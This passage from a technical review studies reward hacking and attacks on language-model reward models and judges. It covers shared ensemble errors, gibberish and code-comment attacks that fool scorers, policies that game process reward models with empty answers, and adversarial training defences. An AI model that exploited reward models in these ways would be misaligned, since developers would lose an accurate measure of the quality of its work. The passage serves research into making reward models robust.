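This has the same form as LipSim's certified radius, but it limits changes to the model rather than the input. Training multiplies $A_j$ by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, so a larger $\epsilon$ makes training more cautious. With $A_j=0.5$ and a feature distance of 2, $\Delta_j$ is 0.25, and the answer keeps 60% of its influence when $\epsilon=0.1$.

Ono and colleagues tested the method on summaries and general instructions, with policies from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. In most settings it had the highest win rate according to a gold reward model, ahead of an ensemble with a disagreement penalty. However, the method only detects judgments that a small change to the output layer could reverse, so a strong, mistaken preference for length would pass as reliable.

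### The limit set by shared errors

The formula for E-LPIPS's average error also applies to an ensemble of reward models. If each of $k$ models has an error $e_i$ with variance $s^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, adding up the $k$ individual terms and the $k(k-1)$ terms for pairs gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\,s^2+k(k-1)\,\rho s^2\Big)=s^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

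With $\rho=0.6$ and five members, this is $0.68s^2$, so the typical error, its square root, falls by only 18%. Ten members give $0.64s^2$, and adding more can never bring it below $0.6s^2$. Five such models reduce error only as much as $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)\approx1.5$ independent ones would.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found about the same value in practice, with four reward models worth roughly 1.5 independent ones. They also worked out what disagreement can reveal. The expected variance among the members' scores is

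$$s^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho),$$

or $0.32s^2$ in the example. Averaging has already removed this part of the error. The remaining $0.68s^2$ is the part that the policy can exploit, and the members' disagreement doesn't measure it. No analysis of the scores alone can recover it, because scores that are all one point too high look exactly like correct scores for an answer that is one point better. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or a program that checks answers.

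Searching through more answers makes the remaining error more harmful. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, Afrin and Shihab prove that the best of $n$ answers is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\log n},$$

apart from any shift that affects every answer to the prompt equally. In the example, the limit for 1,000 answers scored by the ensemble equals the limit for about 110 answers scored by one model. Five reward models therefore allow about nine times as many draws before the possible error reaches the same size.

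As with E-LPIPS, even this is optimistic, because an optimizer selects for errors that the members share. Suppose five reward models make independent errors with variance 1, but all overrate lists by 3 points, and only 1% of answers are lists. Across randomly drawn answers, the correlation between the models' errors is just 0.08, and by the formula, averaging removes almost three-quarters of the error variance. Yet 100 draws include at least one list 63% of the time, and if the answers are equally good, a list then nearly always gets the highest average score. Adding more members would make the problem slightly worse, because it would reduce the random errors that occasionally let another answer score higher.

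*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. An ensemble of unbiased reward models leads toward the policy that is best under the true reward, but if the models share a bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that is best under the biased reward.

More sophisticated ways of combining scores have not solved the problem. Afrin and Shihab had a very small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems, then used five reward models to choose among them. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Using the mean score selected a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score, penalizing disagreement, and giving less weight to correlated models each did so for 13, and the best single model, chosen on separate problems, did so for 9. These counts are too small to rank the rules, but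 every rule failed on most of the 44 problems that had a correct answer available.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers now often use general language models to grade answers, and they can form a panel of models from competing companies. These models differ in architecture and training data, so one might expect much more diversity than Eisenstein and colleagues got by varying random seeds.

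In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the tests asked how two short texts relate, for example whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise this above 2.6.

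| Dataset | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Predicted vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% |

On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on about a third of the items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Weighting the judges by reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual and predicted votes, even when it used the correct answers. Kohli also found two effective votes on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers.

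Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The experiment also involved no optimization. Yue and Vance (2026) added optimization in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* by using judges as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know".

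The judges accepted many wrong answers at their default setting, so the researchers made them stricter. The stricter judges then rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training with one of these judges, the Qwen model declined to name 82% of the former capitals it had known, and the Llama model declined to name 98%. Training with a majority vote of five judges gave similar results, 85% and 95%. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. Strictness explains part of the loss, since the two models also lost 19% and 50% of these capitals when trained with an answer key that had random rejections added.

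This shows how reinforcement learning can magnify an error that judges share, although it isn't reward hacking, because the errors are false low scores. The 750 training questions included only 12 about former capitals that the model answered correctly. The strict judge rejected 11 of those answers, which was enough to make the model avoid the whole category.

When the judge gave falsely high scores to individual wrong answers, only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A reward for long answers, by contrast, spread to new questions in all eight runs. The most damaging shared errors are probably those that a policy can associate with an easily recognized feature, such as length, format or topic. The outputs that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to prevent fit this pattern.

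Yue and Vance got better results by removing the judges. Before training, they sampled 32 of the model's own answers to each question and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of the samples agreed on it. Across both models and three datasets, this produced about as much true reward as training with an answer key, and the models lost only 9% and 11% of the former capitals. The method needs short answers that a program can match, and it worked less well where the model was confidently wrong.

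### Averaging one reward model over altered inputs

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) builds a self-ensemble from one text reward model and is the closest counterpart to E-LPIPS. It puts a grading instruction before the prompt and answer, scores the same answer under six wordings of that instruction, and averages the results. For each wording, it averages 12 scores, each computed with different parts of the small output module randomly switched off. The table shows how each step changed a reward model built on Llama 3, tested on one set of human comparisons.

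| Version | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 64.3% | 2.1 |
| With a grading instruction | 73.0% | 1.6 |
| Average over 4 instructions | 73.9% | 1.1 |
| Average over 4 instructions and 4 random versions of the output module | 75.1% | 0.8 |
| Average over 6 instructions and 12 random versions | 75.5% | 0.7 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the instruction, while averaging mainly made the scores steadier. Xue then used PIRA for reinforcement learning, with a larger gold model as the measure of true quality. The gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but with PIRA it kept rising and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. This is encouraging, but the comparison changed the instruction and the averaging together, so averaging may explain only part of the improvement.

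Scoring under six instructions takes six times as much computation, whereas the 12 random versions of the output module add only about 7%. Xue also compared PIRA with weight averaging. When both used a grading instruction, their average accuracies differed by no more than half a percentage point on all four language models tested. However, the weight-averaged model combined three checkpoints from a single training run, which were probably less diverse than Ramé and colleagues' separately fine-tuned models.

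Unlike E-LPIPS, which alters the images it compares, PIRA alters only the instruction. An answer padded to gain reward therefore has the same padding under all six instructions. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested similar averaging on vision-language models that score progress on a task. Averaging over paraphrased task descriptions reduced prediction errors and contradictory rankings, but a noticeable number of contradictions remained.

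Paraphrasing the answer would be closer to what E-LPIPS does. *reWordBench* (2025) does this during training, with the loss

$$\big(r(x,y)-q\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $q$ is the target score, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of answer $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalizes a difference between their scores. Reward models trained this way also became more robust to kinds of changes that the training had not included, and they need no extra computation when scoring.

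Paraphrasing an answer can expose a reward model's error if the error depends on particular words, but paraphrases of a confident false answer are also confident and false. Separately pretrained models may disagree about such an answer if their errors come from different internal features. But if labelers consistently preferred confident answers, every model trained on their choices can learn to overrate them, in which case neither ensembling the models nor averaging over paraphrases will help.

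## 2025 to 2026: Direct attacks on text reward models

In the ensemble experiments, policies came across a reward model's errors during training. From 2025, researchers also searched for such errors deliberately, as others had done with LPIPS. They targeted models fitted to human comparisons and newer kinds of scorer.

### What supplies the reward in 2026

Training on human preferences still usually gets its reward from a model that gives each answer a single number, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026). Developers often use this reward model late in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model that trained first on tasks a program can check, then on human preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for another open model, puts the preference stage last because a learned reward is easy to exploit and a late stage gives the policy less time to exploit it.

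Other developers use a language model as a judge. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring and ranking them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops single-number reward models. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using a rubric (a written list of criteria). In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a separate judge checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, minus penalties for specified mistakes.

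Process reward models, used mostly in mathematics, score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats them as implicit rubrics for individual steps.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites evidence that judges which reason in words generalize better than ordinary reward models and so reduce reward hacking. These judges still make serious errors. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges accepted trivial inputs with no real reasoning as correct up to 80–90% of the time.

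### Rankings that change with the wording

*reWordBench* tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench. Seven output a score, and three are language models that pick the better of two answers. The researchers altered the benchmark's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, without tuning the changes to any particular model. The table shows how often three of the models preferred the better answer before and after five of these changes, compared with 50% for guessing.

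| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random social media handle | 92% → 90% | 89% → 88% | 93% → 93% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap the format of final answers in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
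| Add comments calling correct code bad and faulty code good | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

A language model wrote the paraphrases and may have changed the meaning of some, which could explain part of that drop. A change in meaning can't explain the result for code comments, because comments don't affect what a program does. When the researchers used comments to label both programs bad, accuracy barely changed, so the models were reacting to the labels, not just to the presence of comments.

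In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution presents its final answer in one format and every wrong solution in another. Swapping the formats lowered the raw scores of correct solutions (false lows) and raised those of wrong ones (false highs), so the models had apparently learned to reward the format.

Some of the largest drops came from changing only the prompt, for example by encoding it in a simple cipher. These drops are weak evidence about reward hacking, because a policy writes only the answers. But a policy could easily learn to praise its own code in comments.

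The researchers' paraphrase training made a reward model more robust. On difficult chat questions, the altered wording lowered accuracy by 8.7 points instead of 16.6, although accuracy on the original questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The researchers also used reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or as training data. A language model judged the output obtained with the robust model to be better in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one.

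### Gibberish that outscores real answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that reward models score highly. They attacked two open 8-billion-parameter reward models from Skywork. One is based on Llama 3.1 and ranked first on RewardBench 2. The other is based on Qwen3, and Rufus-Air's developers used it for their preference stage.

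The attacker is a language model that starts out writing ordinary answers. A fixed rule replaces its tokens (words or parts of words) with others, which turns the answer into gibberish, and the reward model scores the result. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker to write whatever scores well after the replacement. One version of the rule shuffles the vocabulary at random. Another looks up the attacker's token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, which differs from the attacker's. The attacker receives only scores, and training has no KL penalty.

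After training on 10,000 real user prompts, the attacker wrote eight answers to each of 100 new prompts. The table gives the average scores and, in brackets, the share of answers that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
| Gibberish, mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
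| Gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

Taken literally, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the worst-case gap of 26 points into odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish to GPT-5's answer. These high scores are clearly false, even without human ratings to confirm it.

Unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the high scores, because random tokens scored badly. With the shuffled vocabulary, the attacker's first outputs against the Llama-based model averaged −18.15, and only 1.1% scored higher than GPT-5's. The attacker learned through training which patterns the reward model overrated. Scores also depended on length. In the version with mismatched vocabularies, the first 1,792 tokens of an output scored about 7 on average, while all 2,048 scored more than 30.

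Flagging unusually high scores could catch such outputs with the Llama-based model, but probably not with the Qwen-based one. When Rufus-Air's developers used the Qwen-based model to score a large set of real chatbot conversations, the answers that people had preferred averaged 17.06, slightly higher than the gibberish.

### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three process reward models with edited solutions, then with a gradient attack, and finally by training policies against them. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate at each step the chance of reaching the right answer. The third was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which looks for the first mistake. The reward for a whole solution, between 0 and 1, was the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest step's score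 for Qwen.

Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness lowered the average reward by at most 0.04, so wording alone did little to make scores falsely low. Logical errors had less consistent effects. Inserting a false assumption lowered the Qwen model's reward by 0.78 on average but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15, which left many faulty solutions with falsely high scores. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are unclear because the study's text describes Skywork as better at detecting the mismatch, but its summary table shows a larger average drop for Qwen.

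In the gradient attack, Tiwari and colleagues searched for up to 100 tokens that, when added to flawed solutions, would raise their reward. They optimized the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high school competition, and tested them on eight solutions to 2025 problems. The smaller Skywork model's average reward on the 2025 solutions rose from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's rose from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

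The researchers suggest that larger size protected the bigger Skywork model and that taking the lowest step score protected Qwen. The attack may also have been too weak, as some attacks on image defenses were. Even on the eight solutions used for optimization, the added tokens lowered Qwen's reward from 0.66 to 0.44, so the search found nothing better than leaving the solutions unchanged.

In the last test, this apparent robustness helped little during training. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the 2024 AIME problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. Against the smaller Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Against Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after writing one sentence that said it would solve the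 problem step by step.

That sentence contains no mistake, so the Qwen model's score of 1.0 was arguably correct for the task it was trained on. But it is falsely high as a reward for solving the problem. Using the lowest step score as the reward encourages this exploit, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

With Skywork, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out why they scored well, the researchers rephrased solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, but only 0.472 once they rephrased the trained policy's solutions. Style therefore accounts for $(0.641-0.472)/(0.641-0.246)$, or 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero during training.

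The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of policy and problems. The AIME is very hard for such a small model, and with 30 problems a year, 3–4% is about one correct answer. The Skywork experiment shows that reward can rise without any improvement, but with accuracy this low, it couldn't have shown a large loss of ability. A stronger policy might have learned something useful before it began to exploit the reward.

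### Would ordinary training find these inputs?

An attack can show that a bad input gets a high score, but the input does harm only if a policy reaches it. A policy might stay away from gibberish because of a KL penalty and because it starts out writing fluent text.

A KL penalty could greatly reduce the reward for gibberish. Suppose the starting policy gives each of 2,048 gibberish tokens a probability of one in 100,000. A policy that always writes those tokens then has a KL divergence of about 23,600 nats from the starting policy. With a penalty weight of 0.01, as in some of Coste and colleagues' runs, the penalty is 236 points, far more than the 26 points by which the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers. The penalty could be smaller in practice, because the gibberish is repetitive and language models give repeated text a higher probability. At an average of one nat per token, it would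 be only about 20 points, and the gibberish would still score higher.

The same penalty is much less effective against Qwen's empty answer. Suppose that the starting policy writes only the opening sentence once in a million attempts. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the starting policy, so a penalty weight of 0.01 subtracts 0.14 points and leaves a reward of 0.86. The flawed solutions in the gradient tests averaged between 0.29 and 0.66. Tiwari and colleagues don't report whether they used a KL penalty, but in this example that weight would not have removed the incentive to give the empty answer.

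Starting from fluent text is a separate obstacle, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. In the attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues, the replacement rule made every output gibberish from the first step, so training could search for high-scoring gibberish from the start. An ordinary policy would rarely write gibberish, and when it did, the score would probably be low, as it was for random tokens. Training would then push the policy back toward real answers. This obstacle can be overcome, since policies trained without a penalty in 2019 went from fluent text to high-scoring nonsense.

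The gibberish result also weakens a reassuring finding by Kwa and colleagues, who searched another reward model for high-scoring token sequences and found none that scored far above normal text. Either that model was more robust or their search was too weak. Their point about the KL divergence required still holds. If the gibberish requires 23,600 nats, a policy uses about 900 nats for each point it gains over a good answer, which is very inefficient under a KL penalty.

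Many developers now train without a KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) both describe such training on tasks that a program checks or a judge grades with a rubric. These runs rely instead on a fluent starting model, limited training and the quality of the reward.

Rufus-Air is the most direct evidence that a vulnerable reward model can still be useful. Its developers optimized against the same Qwen-based model that had given high scores to gibberish, added a penalty for long answers, and kept the version from iteration 29. Its win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A separate language model judged these comparisons, and it could have some of the same biases as the reward model. But the win rates would almost certainly have collapsed if the policy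 had started producing gibberish.

Policies in the same project did find simpler exploits in other stages. When the developers used about ten rubric criteria per task, including optional ones, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to satisfy as many criteria as possible. During web search training, a bonus for giving a final answer in the required format taught the policy to guess without searching, so the developers removed the bonus. Language models already do both of these things occasionally.

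A policy can also get worse while its output remains readable. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using smaller language models as judges and a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. The training method discouraged large departures from the starting policy, but with one judge that reasoned before choosing, the policy's quality rating still peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On a fixed set of stories, judges that reasoned agreed with the larger model more often than judges that answered immediately, but in seven of eight comparisons they led to policies with lower peak ratings. The larger model was trained on Reddit votes and matched them 79% of the time, so its ratings only approximate the stories' quality.

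## 2025 to 2026: Adversarial training of reward models

A developer whose reward model overrates some bad answers can stop training the policy early or penalize its drift from the starting model. The developer can also repair the reward model by finding those answers and training it to score them correctly. R-LPIPS and robust CLIP took this approach for image metrics, with very different results. It is harder for text, which has no equivalent of the small limit on pixel changes that keeps an altered image close to the original. The developer therefore needs another way to know that a high-scoring answer is bad.

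### Training a policy to find disagreement

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues used a second reward model to recognize the bad answers. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that score above average on the target model $r_1$ and as low as possible on the second model $r_2$. With both sets of scores rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the attacker's reward is

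$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to prompt $x$, and $C$ is a penalty for falling below that average. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. With $\lambda=10$, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21 points, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27.

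This is close to Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation competition and has the same weakness, since it can't find bad answers that both models overrate.

The researchers attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged about 50 answers for each combination of model and attack. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attack's answer above an ordinary answer that people considered better. The last column gives the success rate for a policy trained in the usual way, but for three times the optimal time.

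| Target | Typical overrated answer | Adv-RM | Ordinary policy, overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | repeats the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | has gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | has no punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Ordinary training therefore reached such answers much less often than a deliberate search did. In a similar test with a gold reward model, the overtrained policy's answers were often still good, apart from quirks such as too much formatting.

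Language models were unreliable judges of these attacks. Llama 405B counted 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, while people counted 83%. Llama-Nemotron and the judge come from the same model family, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labeled the ordinary one as better. They kept only the bad answers on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the bad answers were too similar to one another.

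With real preference data, policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Language models and a separate reward model scored the policies, so the exact factor is uncertain. In the test with a gold model, the best true score rose only slightly, and the main benefit was a smaller drop afterward. A developer who could measure true quality throughout training could get most of the same result by stopping at the right time, but without that measurement a longer safe period is valuable. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Accuracy on RewardBench was essentially unchanged, at 84.0% compared with 83.3%.

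The experiment also helps explain why penalizing disagreement within an ensemble has mixed results. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). Strong disagreement is a useful warning that an answer may be bad, but penalizing small disagreements about ordinary answers mostly adds noise.

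### Using the reward model to guide the search

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, needed no second reward model. Their method, REFORM, gets its evidence of quality from the policy that writes the answer. To find false highs, they start with a policy trained on reversed human preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each position, the program considers the five tokens that this policy $\pi^-$ rates most likely and picks the token $v$ that maximizes

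$$r(x,[y_{<i},v])+\alpha\log\pi^-(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term raises the reward and the second keeps the text fluent. To find false lows, they start with a policy trained on the real preferences and choose tokens that lower the reward. Reward models learn from complete answers, so scoring unfinished ones is only an approximation, but it avoids training a separate attacker.

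One response that scored too high was a misspelled set of instructions for stealing personal data. It scored 6.03, while the two answers to that request in the original data, which also gave instructions, scored 3.38 and 2.84. A typo-filled refusal to help with a cyberattack scored too low. It received −1.21, while an answer that suggested ways to carry out the attack received 2.08.

For retraining, Pathmanathan and Huang chose the 5% of comparisons that the reward model predicted most confidently, because earlier work had found that these have the most influence on what it learns. They generated a new version of each answer and kept those that reversed the ranking. Versions that the model had wrongly scored low became the preferred answers in new pairs, and versions it had wrongly scored high became the rejected ones. On one of their two safety datasets, this increased the training set from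 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

The retraining method had a large effect on accuracy, even though there was little new data. On ordinary comparisons, the original model was 68.8% accurate, and a model retrained from scratch on the old and new pairs together was 67.0% accurate. Fine-tuning the original model on the new pairs alone cut its accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. On the other dataset, retraining from scratch lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the losses from retraining from scratch amount to nine pairs on the first and three on the second.

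The retrained models were more robust on average to needless length, repeated harmful words and misspellings, but slightly less robust to capitalized harmful words. Best-of-16 sampling and two kinds of policy training with these models produced answers that another language model rated as slightly less harmful, with similar readability. But the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, so they don't show whether REFORM delays overoptimization as Adv-RM did.

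### Does training against one attack help against another?

Both projects tested a repaired reward model mainly on attacks or alterations they chose themselves. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested each kind of adversarial training against several attacks. They also included two kinds of search model, retrievers, which find relevant passages in a large collection, and rerankers, which order a short list of passages. Like reward models, both score text, and an attacker wants a bad text to outscore a good one.

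Their main reward model had 3 billion parameters. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good answer and three worse ones, and edited the worse answers until they outscored the good one. They used three kinds of edit:

- *Crude edits* insert, delete or swap characters and words.
- *Gradient-guided swaps* use the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, which usually produces nonsense.
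- *Fluent word swaps* use another language model to suggest words that fit the context.

Each attack could make up to 512 edits. It kept 16 versions of the answer at a time and tried 16 changes to each, for a maximum of about 131,000 candidates. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted any increase in its score as an error.

For training, they made a single change to each text and penalized the reward model only if the change raised the score. If $\tilde y$ is the altered version of answer $y$, the penalty is

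$$w\,\max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

This avoids a problem in adversarial training for image quality metrics, where researchers had to decide how much an attack had reduced an image's true quality. Here the score of a damaged answer may fall by any amount, as long as it doesn't rise. The researchers also tried PGD, the standard method for images. They applied it by slightly shifting the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The combined version used crude edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and PGD.

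The table shows attack success rates at medium training strength. The numbers in brackets are average edits, with each failed attack counted as 512.

| Training | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
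| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Combined training reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but fluent word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. Successful attacks did become harder, needing about 70 edits instead of 45 with fluent swaps, and about 141 instead of 73 with gradient-guided swaps.

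Fluent swaps are the most worrying of these attacks for policy training because they require no access to the reward model's internals and produce more readable text than the others. But some of their successes may not be errors by the reward model, since the test counts every reversed ranking as a failure even though a word swap could improve an answer, for example by correcting a wrong number.

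Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another, though this depended on the type of scorer. Training on inserted sentences also gave reward models some protection against edits, but it made edits slightly more successful against rerankers, with the success rate of gradient-guided swaps rising from 97.9% to 100%. Training rerankers on crude edits cut the success rate of those edits from 94.2% to 75.6%, but inserted sentences then raised the scores of good passages slightly more often than before.

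PGD gave some of the weakest protection, even though it is the method closest to adversarial training for images. It trains the model on small shifts in a token's internal representation, which usually don't correspond to any real word, so the training covers inputs that no text attacker can produce. At both the lowest and highest strengths tested, PGD raised the reward model's error rate on inserted sentences to about 4%.

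Training on paraphrases also helped little. *reWordBench* had found that similar training helped with other changes in wording, but those changes were fixed in advance. Tamber and colleagues searched for edits that fooled each model, which is a much harder test.

A defense can look much more effective than it is if the attacker's search is too small. A search with 8 versions, 8 changes to each and 128 steps succeeded 9.3% of the time against a retriever trained on crude edits and 72.2% of the time against the ordinary retriever. The full search succeeded 78.0% of the time against the trained retriever and 99.7% against the ordinary one. A researcher who ran only the smaller search would have concluded that training prevented most attacks. Researchers overestimated several defenses for image classifiers in the same way.

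More preference data may provide as much robustness as adversarial training. Tamber and colleagues also attacked a Skywork reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model but trained on 26 million comparisons, apparently without adversarial training. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded 68.3% of the time, about as often as against the model with combined training. Fluent swaps succeeded 89.7% of the time, with an average of 180 edits, which made the Skywork model harder to fool with them than the combined-training model. Part of this robustness could come from larger score gaps between good and bad answers rather than better judgment of altered text. The 8-billion-parameter version was easier to fool than the 3-billion one, and gradient-guided swaps succeeded against it 88.0% of the time, so a larger model isn't always more robust.

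### Policies trained on the hardened models

Tamber and colleagues then trained policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and hardened reward models of the same sizes. With the 8-billion-parameter models and a KL penalty weight of 0.01, a language model judge preferred the policy trained against the hardened reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary one in 42.6%, with the rest tied. Doubling the penalty weight widened the margin slightly, to 46.1% against 39.9%. Policies trained against hardened models also tended to drift less from their starting point.

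Hardening made this reward model slightly more accurate on ordinary comparisons (67.8% instead of 66.9%), which could explain some of the gain. But a version with stronger adversarial training had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary model, at 67.1%, and its policy still won by 46.5% to 42.5%, so robustness probably contributed too.

The benefit was modest, however, and the experiment wasn't a severe test of reward hacking. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model also improved, beating the original language model by 55.5% to 39.2%, compared with 57.5% to 38.4% for the policy trained on the medium-strength hardened model. The researchers didn't keep training until true quality fell, so the experiment doesn't show how much further a policy can safely go. Their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and a different run could change a gap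 of four points.

### Reducing the influence of unreliable scores

Ono and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and gave less influence to answers whose scores would cross the group average if the model's output layer changed slightly.

Their weighting factor, $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, can reverse the training signal. If the smallest change that would move an answer, $\Delta$, is 0.05 and the caution setting, $\epsilon$, is 0.1, the factor is −1. Training then discourages an answer that the reward model rated slightly above average.

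The largest reported gain was for a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarized Reddit posts. A gold reward model scored its summaries above human-written ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning, 21.0% after ordinary training and 60.0% with this method. The gold score under ordinary training peaked partway through, but even a policy taken at that peak would have been worse than the one this method produced. With a somewhat larger Qwen policy, the method did no better than ordinary training (66.0% against 66.9%).

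The weighting didn't replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the true score collapsed with or without their method. They also chose every method's settings using the gold model, which a developer working with real human preferences wouldn't have.

*HARVE* (2026) edits the reward model's output layer directly, without retraining. It needs pairs of good answers and bad ones that exploit a known weakness. For each weakness, it takes the pairs in which the bad answer scores higher and averages the difference between the two answers' internal features. It then removes these directions from the output weights:

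$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w,$$

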